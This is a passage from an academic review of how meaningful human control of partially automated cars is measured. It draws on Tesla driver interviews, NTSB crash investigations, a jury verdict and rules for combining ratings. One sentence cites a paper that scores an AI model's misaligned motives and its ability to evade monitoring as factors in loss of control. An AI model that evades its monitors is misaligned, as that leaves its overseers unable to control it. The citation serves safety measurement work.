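Interviews can show what drivers believe about their cars, which sensors can't detect. Between February and June 2022, a team led from Delft interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom, for 78 minutes on average, about two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways. FSD Beta, a test version that Tesla gave to selected owners, could also drive on city streets and turn at junctions. The participants had used Autopilot for about 27 months on average and FSD Beta for about eight, whereas many participants in the Delft simulator study had hardly used automated cars.

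Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, first used the interviews to study how the systems change drivers' behaviour. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, then used 99 of them to judge whether the two systems meet the tracking and tracing conditions, leaving out four in German to avoid translation errors. Nobody had asked the drivers about meaningful human control. Nordhoff had collected the data for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which is about why drivers and cars switch the automation off.

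### Scoring tracking from transcripts

For tracking, Suryana and colleagues considered two agents, the driver and the carmaker, and treated their reasons as expectations about safety. They used transcripts to judge whether each expectation was met. They counted the carmaker's expectation as met if the driver described a feature working as Tesla describes it on its website. They counted the driver's expectation as met if the driver spoke of the feature with trust or a feeling of safety, using words such as "rely" or "relax". They did this for automatic emergency braking, collision warning, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, which corrects the steering to keep the car in its lane.

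The interviewers had not asked about these features directly, so the researchers used a computer to search the transcripts for mentions of them. They chose a few words for each feature, such as "emergency" and "braking", and added others, such as "urgent" and "deceleration", using GloVe, a program that finds words occurring in similar contexts. After removing common words from the transcripts, the computer picked out passages where the words for a feature appeared within 20 words of each other. The researchers read these passages and gave each one a plus or minus for the carmaker's expectation and another for the driver's.

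More than 80% of the passages about blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance received two pluses. Passages about emergency braking and collision warning received about as many double minuses as double pluses. The table gives examples.

| Feature | Met both expectations | Met only the carmaker's | Met neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed cars the driver could not see | None listed | Sunlight blinded a camera |
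| Lane departure avoidance | Held the lane on long motorway trips | Passed too close to parked cars | Stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the side | Warned of a car still far ahead | Sounded each time the software restarted |
| Emergency braking | Stopped for a car the driver had missed | Braked in a way the driver disliked | Braked for nothing |

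In every passage where a feature failed to work as Tesla describes, the driver felt unsafe or lost trust. Some drivers also felt unsafe with a feature that worked as described.

Some of these accounts give the kind of evidence a test of tracking needs. A car that brakes for nothing is responding without a reason, and one that drives towards debris on the road is failing to respond to a reason. CARE-Drive could not have revealed either failure because it bypassed perception.

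The percentages are much less informative because they are based on counts of passages in conversations, not on how often a feature works. A blind-spot display that works for 10,000 lane changes may come up once in an interview, and so may a single emergency stop. The interviewers also asked drivers about situations in which they felt unsafe, which encourages stories of failure. A driver who told such a story without using any of the search words would not be counted.

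The search also did not separate the features clearly. Its terms for lane departure avoidance included "road", "highway", "keeping" and "maintain", and the passages quoted there mostly praise the ordinary steering of Autopilot or FSD Beta. The high score therefore probably reflects steering on motorways. The coding covers little else of the driving itself. The other three features warn the driver or brake in an emergency, and there is no category for the turns, merges and choices at junctions that an FSD Beta driver has to supervise.

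Tesla's description of a feature is also a poor substitute for the carmaker's reasons, since Tesla could raise its score by promising less on its website. Even if the description stays the same, the score depends heavily on the coder's judgment. In one story, the car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the feature was functioning as intended because it kept the car in its lane, but they gave the carmaker's expectation a minus. They had no second coder check such decisions, and they acknowledge leaving out other road users and every expectation except safety.

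### Feeling safe when the car does something else

An earlier paper on the same interviews gives reason to doubt that feeling safe shows the car met the driver's expectations. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, ran a similar search for four driving tasks: accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. They judged whether the car had done what the driver expected, which they called tracking the driver's reasons, and separately whether the driver felt safe and whether the driver trusted the car. The table adds up their counts for the four tasks.

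| What the driver reported | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Every time a driver felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what the driver expected. This may be partly because people who explain why they felt unsafe usually describe something unexpected. Feeling safe was a less dependable sign, since in 13 of 54 passages the driver felt safe although the car had not tracked the driver's reasons.

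Some of these drivers felt safe because they could correct the car. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked by hand when the car was slow to stop at a stop sign. The car and driver together responded to the reason for stopping, which is what the 2018 account of tracking requires. But a coder who relies on drivers' reports of feeling safe would credit the car with corrections the driver made.

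The coding of other cases depends on whose reason, or which reason, the coder considers. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues coded this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. The car went against the driver's expectation about the lane but served the wish to arrive sooner, which is more distal on the proximity scale.

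The 2025 coding also combines trust and perceived safety into a single plus or minus, while Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust autopilot'*, treat trust as a belief that comes before the feeling of safety. The distinction matters because a sensible driver may withhold trust from a system that works well. One driver in the 2024 paper thought Autopilot could probably brake faster than a person, but still relied on his own judgement in case it didn't. Level 2 drivers should think this way, but the 2025 scheme would count his caution against the car and a complacent driver's trust in its favour.

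### Scoring tracing from drivers' answers

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the person who has to understand the system and accept responsibility, because Tesla's guidelines assign the driver that role. They used Tesla's instructions to FSD Beta users to define knowledge as keeping both hands on the wheel and staying alert, capability as being ready to correct the car, and moral awareness as accepting responsibility for its operation. The interviews included questions on all three, so they did not need a keyword search. They grouped the answers into themes and kept every theme that at least five drivers mentioned.

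| Criterion | What drivers said | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: hands on the wheel | They keep both hands on it | 39 |
| | They keep one hand on it | 13 |
| | It depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Knowledge: staying alert | They watch their surroundings | 17 |
| | It varies on motorways | 7 |
| | It depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Capability | They are ready to steer | 19 |
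| | They are ready to use the pedals | 10 |
| | It depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Moral awareness | They accept control and responsibility | 19 |

Suryana and colleagues conclude from these answers that drivers know what Tesla requires of them but follow it selectively. Given this and the failures of tracking, they conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control.

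The later paper's counts of hand positions are doubtful. Nordhoff and colleagues had found 63 drivers in the same interviews who drove one-handed with Autopilot, compared with 13 in the later paper. They had also found 21 who took both hands off for longer than the system allows, some by hanging a weight on the wheel. They used more of the interview, including a question that asked drivers to pick a picture of their hand position. The later paper relied on the question "Do you typically keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times?" Drivers who keep only one hand on the wheel may answer yes, and none of the three quotations that illustrate two-handed driving mentions both hands.

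The figure for moral awareness is also hard to interpret. Nineteen drivers affirmed their responsibility, but the paper does not report how many disagreed or gave no answer, so we can't infer that the other 80 felt less responsible. The question is missing from the published questionnaire, and the researchers inferred its content from what drivers said as they read it aloud. Some answers are about the law. One driver expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot, but he could believe that without regarding the car's actions as his own.

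A driver can obey an instruction about hands without understanding what the system can do. The interviewers also asked questions closer to understanding, such as whether Autopilot makes driving autonomous and whether it has no safety issues. Suryana and colleagues mention that participants generally understood the system's limitations, but they did not use these questions to score tracing. The capability criterion has a similar weakness, because a driver who says she is ready to brake may still brake too late.

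The study's choice of the driver as the responsible person is a more basic problem. Under the 2018 definition, the tracing condition is meant to establish whether a responsible person exists, and that person need not be the driver. The study accepts the carmaker's view that it is the driver, then tests drivers against the carmaker's instructions. A driver who follows every instruction would pass, even if Tesla's engineers knew of a weakness she had never heard of. This is the split between knowledge and responsibility that led Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to criticise Level 2 cars. The interviews can show that drivers fall short of the role Tesla gives them, but not whether someone at Tesla meets the tracing condition, because nobody interviewed the people who design the system.

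### Months of use, and different roads

The interviews are more valuable for what drivers volunteered about their habits. In Nordhoff and colleagues' analysis, 46 drivers described taking their eyes off the road or failing to monitor the car with Autopilot on, and one claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. Fifteen described letting their minds wander or nodding off. Forty-eight had used Autopilot on roads or in conditions it wasn't designed for, sometimes because they didn't know its limits and sometimes to test them. An hour-long experiment could not have found these habits, and even in their month-long Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around alerts.

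The same people supervised FSD Beta more carefully, although it was the worse system. Twenty-five said that it increased their workload, and one reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Drivers described gripping the wheel and holding a foot over a pedal because they expected the car to make a mistake at any moment. If that pattern is general, a car that tracks its driver's reasons better may weaken the driver's part in tracing, because the driver stops preparing for the cases in which the car fails.

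The interviews can't establish that reliability caused the difference. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which demand less attention than city streets, and they had used it more than three times as long as FSD Beta. Suryana and colleagues found that drivers also relaxed more on familiar or empty roads. An evaluator would want to know on which roads and with which system attention drops, which a single rating for "driver attention" would not show.

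Drivers' admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances, because people have more motive to exaggerate how alert they are than to invent a story about falling asleep at the wheel. But the admissions do not show how common such behaviour is. The researchers recruited through online communities for Tesla owners, 91% of the participants were men, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users, partly by their safety scores. Nordhoff and colleagues expect such early adopters to be more enthusiastic than other drivers and perhaps more willing to test the system's limits.

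### After the Beta

The contrast between a relaxing Autopilot and a demanding FSD Beta may no longer hold, because the software has changed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that with the current system, FSD (Supervised), the driver chooses a destination and the car does all the driving, usually without intervention. The system is still Level 2, and the driver is always responsible, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

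Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, after the Beta phase. Fifteen of them used it for at least 90% of their driving. Some now described the kind of inattention the earlier drivers had reported with Autopilot. One had briefly fallen asleep on the highway, and another said it was possible to zone out and forget about driving. Others stayed wary because the car could still surprise them. One, who had driven through certain intersections about a hundred times, said the car nearly always behaved the same way there but then suddenly did something different.

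This study uses a theory of vulnerability and does not score tracking or tracing, but it contains evidence on both parts of tracing. Participants had little or no formal instruction, and many learned from YouTube or other owners. One said, "You are the only person responsible for your safety," and added that no company or government would be liable. That driver accepts responsibility but also complains that nobody else shares it. The 2025 coding would record only the acceptance.

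The study is small, and the researchers found some participants through other participants. News reports suggest that other drivers are inattentive too. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports dozens of dangerous cases in the US and Canada. We can't calculate a rate from those cases without knowing how many people use the system and how far they drive.

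Nobody appears to have repeated the coding for tracking and tracing with users of the newer software. One of the 17 drivers said that drivers have to relearn what the car can and cannot do after each update, so a driver who understood her car's limits in March may be wrong about them in July. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because new updates would have left participants talking about different versions. An interviewer repeating the work would therefore need to record the software version and ask the same questions again after an update.

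## What do analyses of fatal crashes show about tracking and tracing?

Interviews depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit, but after a serious crash, investigators can often recover a second-by-second record of what the car detected and where the driver was looking. Some researchers have used such cases to judge whether anyone had meaningful human control at the time.

### Three crashes

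In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes in the US. The first was the fatal 2016 collision between a Tesla and a lorry in Florida. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries.

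The paper distinguishes meaningful human control from operational control (steering, braking and accelerating). The automation had operational control in all three crashes. By that measure there was no gap in control, because the car either keeps control or returns it to the driver, whether or not the driver is ready. The gap appears only when one considers what the people and the machine were capable of.

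| | Tracking | Tracing: understanding and ability | Tracing: moral awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Not met | Not met, since people monitor automation poorly and none of the three avoided the crash | Drivers should be expected to have it |
| Designers | Not met | Apparently met, since makers warn about the limits of their systems | Limited, since makers use disclaimers as a shield |

Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three cars was under meaningful human control, and they extend this to Levels 1 to 3 in general. These are yes-or-no verdicts, unlike the graded ratings of the evaluation cascade.

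The paper's argument on tracking is that morality, law and social expectation all favour braking for a pedestrian or a parked car, and none of the three cars braked suitably. The paper is inconsistent about whether the systems tracked the drivers' reasons. Its summary table lists a failure of tracking, but according to its text the systems might in some sense have met the condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had likewise counted the 2016 Tesla as responsive to its driver's proximal reasons.

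The argument on tracing is weaker. The researchers use the makers' disclaimers both as evidence that designers know the limits of their systems and as evidence that designers don't accept responsibility. But lawyers may write disclaimers that engineers find embarrassing, and the researchers did not interview any engineers. They also infer the drivers' lack of ability partly from the crashes themselves, which is the kind of circular explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. Their other evidence, that people in general are bad at monitoring automation, isn't circular.

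The analyses also relied on limited evidence, using a preliminary report for the Tempe crash and police statements in the press for the California crash.

### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates crashes to find their causes and does not assign blame. Calvert and colleagues gave early figures for the Tempe crash in writing that the car detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that it had to brake. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), corrects these figures to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

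More importantly, the 2020 paper is wrong that the software dismissed the pedestrian as an anomaly. The software tracked her until the crash but kept changing its classification of her. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened |
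|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
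| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | The operator turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 63 kilometres an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently recognised them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. Uber's engineers included the one-second pause deliberately because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. They left emergencies to the operator, but the car did not warn the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car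 would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe.

Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

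These findings are better evidence about tracking than the collision itself, because they describe how the car would have behaved on other nights. Uber also reran the Tempe scene in simulation, using software that kept objects' earlier positions and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because only the software differed, the comparison shows that the original software lacked the necessary responsiveness.

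The pause did respond to a human reason, because braking hard for a false alarm is also dangerous. An evaluator who counted only the engineers' reasons would find that the car followed them exactly. Concluding that tracking failed requires the moral judgement that the pedestrian's safety should have outweighed the risk of a false alarm. That judgement is easy to defend here, but it doesn't come from the car's data.

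### Who met which part of tracing?

The operator is the obvious person to trace a crash to. Calvert and colleagues thought it unclear how well the three drivers were trained, but the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator in that crash had completed a three-week course that included closed-track practice with dummies stepping into the road, and had ridden the same route 73 times with the automation on.

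The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review falls within that range, so the margin may have been narrow, and the NTSB says only that such an operator would "likely" have had enough time. The actual operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact.

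Before the Tempe crash, Uber had banned phones at the wheel and told operators that their job was to step in. Under the wording of the 2018 definition, the operator arguably met the tracing condition, even though the pedestrian died. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the condition was not met, because they include the ability to keep monitoring. A tracing score for the crash would therefore depend more on the choice of reading than on anything the investigators found.

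Others at Uber had part of what tracing requires. The developers knew about the pause because they had designed it. Managers had moved from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, saying that a new tablet made the job simple enough. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Managers therefore knew that operators were using phones, yet the company had no dedicated safety manager.

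| Candidate | Understanding of the system | Ability to prevent the crash | Awareness of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Trained and tested | Probably, if she had been watching | Instructed in her duty, which she neglected |
| Developers | Knew how the car handled emergencies | Could have changed the software, and later did | Not established |
| Managers | Knew of phone use, underestimated inattention | Could have kept the second operator and watched the video | Spread thinly, with nobody solely in charge of safety |
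| Arizona officials | Little, since they required no safety plan | Could have required one | Not established |

Arizona did not ask companies to submit an application if they tested with a person in the car, so its officials were hardly in a position to understand the system. Calvert and colleagues suggest that approval authorities might satisfy tracing, but Arizona's officials would not have done so.

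The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. These findings about causes don't settle whether any of these people met the tracing condition. The entries for moral awareness are the hardest to fill because investigators had no reason to ask about it.

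### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The Tempe car was a prototype with a paid operator, whereas NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a car sold to the public. The car's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways.

In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 120 kilometres an hour hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 117 kilometres an hour, in roadworks with a limit of 72, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and thinks she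 was probably using her phone. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

Above 105 kilometres an hour, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, although drivers can use hands-free driving at up to 129 kilometres an hour. Ford made this choice to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can react to stationary cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to do so at such speeds in the dark. As in Tempe, the engineers had weighed false alarms against missed obstacles and relied on a human to notice the obstacles that the system missed.

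The owner's manual does not say that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at these speeds, which casts doubt on the NTSB's view that the San Antonio driver understood the system's limitations. The agency based that view on the fact that he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about it afterwards. But a driver can be very familiar with a car and still expect it to slow down for a stopped Honda. Here too, the driver was responsible while the maker had the relevant knowledge.

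It is harder to tell whether anyone at Ford saw themselves as answerable. The company told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, which is about what Ford designed the system to do. A spokesperson's statement is no better evidence of an engineer's moral awareness than a disclaimer is. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

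In both crashes, an evaluator who used the driver monitoring data to score control would also have given the driver a nearly perfect score just before impact. The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for no more than about a second in total (one passage of the report says 0.4 seconds at most), yet the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its timer, and the amended UN regulation sets the same minimum. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's eyes as on the road for the full five seconds, probably because she was holding her phone in front of it.

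### A jury's percentages

Courts do something like scoring when they divide fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed a young woman standing beside the vehicle and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

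The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault and doesn't measure its part in control, because fault shares have to add up to 100% and tracing scores do not. A jury could divide the fault 67 to 33 in a crash where both the driver and an engineer understood the system perfectly and accepted responsibility for it, and also in a crash where neither did. The tracing condition is fully met in the first crash and not at all in the second, so the split doesn't show how well anyone met it.

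A company's share of fault also does not identify any one person who meets the tracing condition. A jury decides about a single event and the parties before it, under the law of one state. Regulators and road builders may have no share because nobody sued them. A verdict can still affect tracing in future, since engineers at a company that has had to pay damages for a design are more likely to see the system's behaviour as their responsibility.

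### Blaming the driver

Jurors are drawn from a public that tends to blame drivers. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people to attribute responsibility for crashes of partially automated cars to the driver, the car and the manufacturer. Participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

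People's judgements of responsibility therefore can't substitute for an assessment of tracing. Someone who sees that a driver had little chance of avoiding the crash and blames her anyway is evidently judging by something other than her ability, perhaps the role she accepted. Lay raters asked "how responsible was the driver?" might well give high, consistent scores to drivers who could have done nothing to prevent the crash.

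Hindsight is a related problem for experts, because people who know how an event ended find the ending more predictable than they would have beforehand. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove towards a colleague dressed like the pedestrian and reported seeing her from 194 metres away, but he was driving at 8 kilometres an hour and looking for a person in the road. The NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is more careful because it allows for drivers who don't look beyond their own lane in a bend.

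The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes describes how much people's ability to detect a hazard depends on whether they expect one. In one laboratory study, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect sudden ones from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the hazards. An investigator who replays a crash knows the scene contains a hazard, whereas the driver had to notice it among thousands of other moments.

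Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by stopping each recording a few seconds before the outcome and mixing in recordings of trips that ended safely. Raters would then have to judge whether the driver was ready without knowing how the trip ended.

### The trips that ended safely

Calvert and colleagues chose their three cases because the cars had crashed, and a car that has driven into something will nearly always fail a tracking test. They acknowledge that a crash doesn't necessarily mean that control was lost, and that a human driver might not have prevented these crashes either. But they generalise from these three cases to all cars at the same levels of automation, which would require knowing how such cars behave on trips that don't end in a crash.

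By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose a pedestrian had crossed in front of the car on 500 of those runs. If the software had slowed the car correctly 490 times and operators had stepped in nine times, the software would have responded correctly in 98% of cases. If it had slowed the car correctly only 300 times and operators had stepped in the other 199 times, the figure would be 60%. There would be one death in either case, and an analysis of the crash alone would be much the same.

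Studying safe trips can also correct the assessment of the driver. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the Tempe operator looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds without incident. She was less attentive then than in the final seconds before the crash, so a measure of control should rate her lower for that earlier moment. A method that begins with crashes would never include it.

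The Ford investigations include a few other drivers who met the same hazards. Shortly before the San Antonio crash, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control came upon the stopped Honda and changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai swerved around the stationary cars but lost control and hit the barriers. These comparisons suggest that an alert driver could have avoided the Honda and that the cars in Philadelphia were harder to avoid, but each involves only one driver, in a different car and at a different speed.

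Larger comparison sets also have problems. California requires companies that test automated cars to report each year how often the automation disengaged, which could serve as a rough record of near misses. But the NTSB notes a criticism that such counts may encourage developers to keep the automation engaged longer, closer to the edge of what is safe. For cars on sale, even the list of crashes is incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. The module that should have recorded what the car detected in San Antonio had saved nothing about the crash, and no federal rule required it to.

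## Can separate indicators be combined into one degree of control?

Calvert and colleagues presented their crash analysis as a table of people and conditions and did not combine the entries. An engineer choosing between two designs, or an authority deciding whether to approve a car, may want a single figure. The Delft group's main attempt at one is the evaluation cascade, which covers only the tracing condition.

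### The evaluation cascade

The cascade probably goes back to Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, who traced control through the components of the vehicle and the driver. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how it works. The evaluator lists the people who might have some control over the system, such as its driver and its designers, and rates each of them on four aspects. The scale has six points with a maximum of 5, so the lowest rating is 0. She then works through the aspects in order:

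1. For each aspect, she keeps only the highest rating that any human received.
2. The highest rating for aspect A becomes the running score.
3. At aspect B, she compares the running score with the highest rating for B and keeps the lower of the two.
4. She does the same at C and D. The running score after D is the final score.

She keeps the highest rating because one capable person may be enough, but the lower of two scores because each aspect depends on those before it. For instance, if no human is involved, there is nobody whose understanding could matter.

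Santoni de Sio and colleagues report the result for a dual-mode vehicle, which either a human or the software can drive.

| Aspect | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A. Exerting operational control | 5 |
| B. Involvement of a human | 4 |
| C. Ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| D. Awareness of one's moral responsibility | 2 |
| Final score | 2 |

They conclude that designers still have much work to do to build meaningful human control into such vehicles. The final score is the lowest of the four highest ratings, so the order of the aspects affects the running score but not the result.

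The order affects what an engineer can learn from the table. The running score can't rise again once a 2 for understanding has lowered it. If the published figures are running scores, awareness would show a 2 even if somebody had earned a 5 for it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat both aspects as weak. But if only understanding is weak, better training might raise the score, while making people more aware of their responsibility would not.

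They also credit the 5 and the 4 to the automated driving system, although their rule counts only humans. If the rule were applied strictly, no human would earn more than 0 for operational control of a Level 4 shuttle, because nobody steers it, and the final score would be 0 however well its engineers understood it. But the theory was meant to allow for meaningful control without a human operator.

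### Ratings that belong to different people

The cascade picks the best rating for each aspect without checking whether one person earned them all. Imagine a Level 2 car whose driver takes her duty seriously but barely understands the software, and a developer who understands it thoroughly but doesn't feel answerable for what it does. These ratings are invented:

| | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
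| Driver | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The car gets a perfect 5, even though no one person has both the understanding and the awareness that tracing requires. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had criticised Level 2 cars for this split, so the cascade can miss the case most central to the theory.

The error can only go in one direction. Take any person on the list. Her lowest rating is no higher than her rating for understanding, which is no higher than the best rating anybody has for understanding. The same is true of the other three aspects. Her lowest rating therefore cannot exceed the lowest of the four best ratings, which is the cascade score. Since this holds for everyone, it holds for whoever has the best lowest rating:

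- best person's lowest rating ≤ lowest of the best ratings

A low score for understanding or awareness is therefore reliable evidence of poor tracing. In the dual-mode example, nobody understood the vehicle at a level above 2, so nobody could have had more than 2 for understanding and awareness together. A high score is much weaker evidence of good tracing, because adding a person to the list can raise the score but never lower it. This favours large organisations. A big carmaker surely employs someone who knows the software well and someone who feels responsible for it, so its cars could score 5 even if these are different people who have never met. Rating "the manufacturer" as a single agent would hide this split by putting both people in one row.

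The theory allows several people to control a car to different extents, and the people whose reasons the car follows need not be the people who satisfy the tracing condition. But the tracing condition requires one person to have both qualities, so dividing them among several people doesn't help defend the cascade.

The evaluator can fix this by first taking the lower of each person's ratings for understanding and awareness, and then picking the person with the highest result. The invented car would score 1. This step should leave out operational control, because an engineer who never drives the car but has a 5 for understanding and a 4 for awareness is a good candidate for tracing, even though the engineer's lowest rating over all four aspects may be 0. Verhagen and colleagues avoided mixing different people's scores in their firefighting study because the five measures they combined all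 described the same participant.

### Other rules for the same ratings

Taking the lowest rating is strict, and an evaluator might prefer a rule that gives credit for higher ratings on other indicators. The table applies four rules to the driver, the developer and the row of highest ratings.

| Rule | Driver | Developer | Highest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 4 | 2 | 5 |
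| Product of the ratings, each divided by 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 1 |
| At least 3 on every aspect | Fails | Fails | Passes |

All four rules give a perfect result for the highest ratings, so the fault in the cascade comes from merging people's ratings first. Changing the final formula would not fix it.

The rules give the driver different scores. An average gives her 4 out of 5 although she hardly understands the car, because her other ratings make up for it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which is about software that reads financial documents, describes such weighted scores as "transparent but compensatory". Changing the weights alters how much one aspect can make up for another but doesn't stop it from doing so. If understanding counted for half the total and the other three aspects shared the rest equally, the driver would still get 3.

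Multiplying indicators penalizes a low score more than averaging them does. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies three scores for an AI model: its misaligned motives, its capability to do harm and its ability to evade monitoring. The paper's premise is that loss of control requires all three, so a model that is poor at evasion remains controllable. The same reasoning suits tracing, because neither understanding nor awareness can make up for a lack of the other. But the product also depends on how many aspects the evaluator scores. A person who scores 4 out of 5 on each of four aspects, counted as 0.8 each, gets 0.41. If the evaluator splits one aspect in two and she scores 4 on both halves, her product falls to 0.33, although she is no less capable.

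Taking a root of the product removes this effect, but a single 0 still makes the combined score 0. The document-recognition paper therefore adds a small offset to each aspect's score. The combined score then depends on the offset, and nothing about the person determines which offset is right. Someone with perfect ratings on three aspects and none on the fourth gets 0.32 with an offset of 0.01 and 0.10 with an offset of 0.0001.

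Thresholds prevent strengths in some aspects from hiding a weakness in another, and the evaluator can set a separate one for each aspect. But they discard degrees, since a person who scores 2 and one who scores 0 both fail a threshold of 3. The document-recognition paper recovers some of this information by sorting systems into tiers, the lowest being for research use only. It recommends reporting combined scores only as secondary summaries, next to all the components. Evaluators should also publish their weights in advance and test how much the result depends on them.

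An uncombined profile lists the eight ratings separately. It gives no ranking, but a reader would immediately see the driver's 1 for understanding.

### Doing arithmetic on ranks

The cascade's ratings come from a Likert scale, the kind that questionnaires use to record how strongly people agree with something. Such a scale is ordinal, so a 4 is more than a 3. Averaging the ratings also requires equal steps between them, and nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

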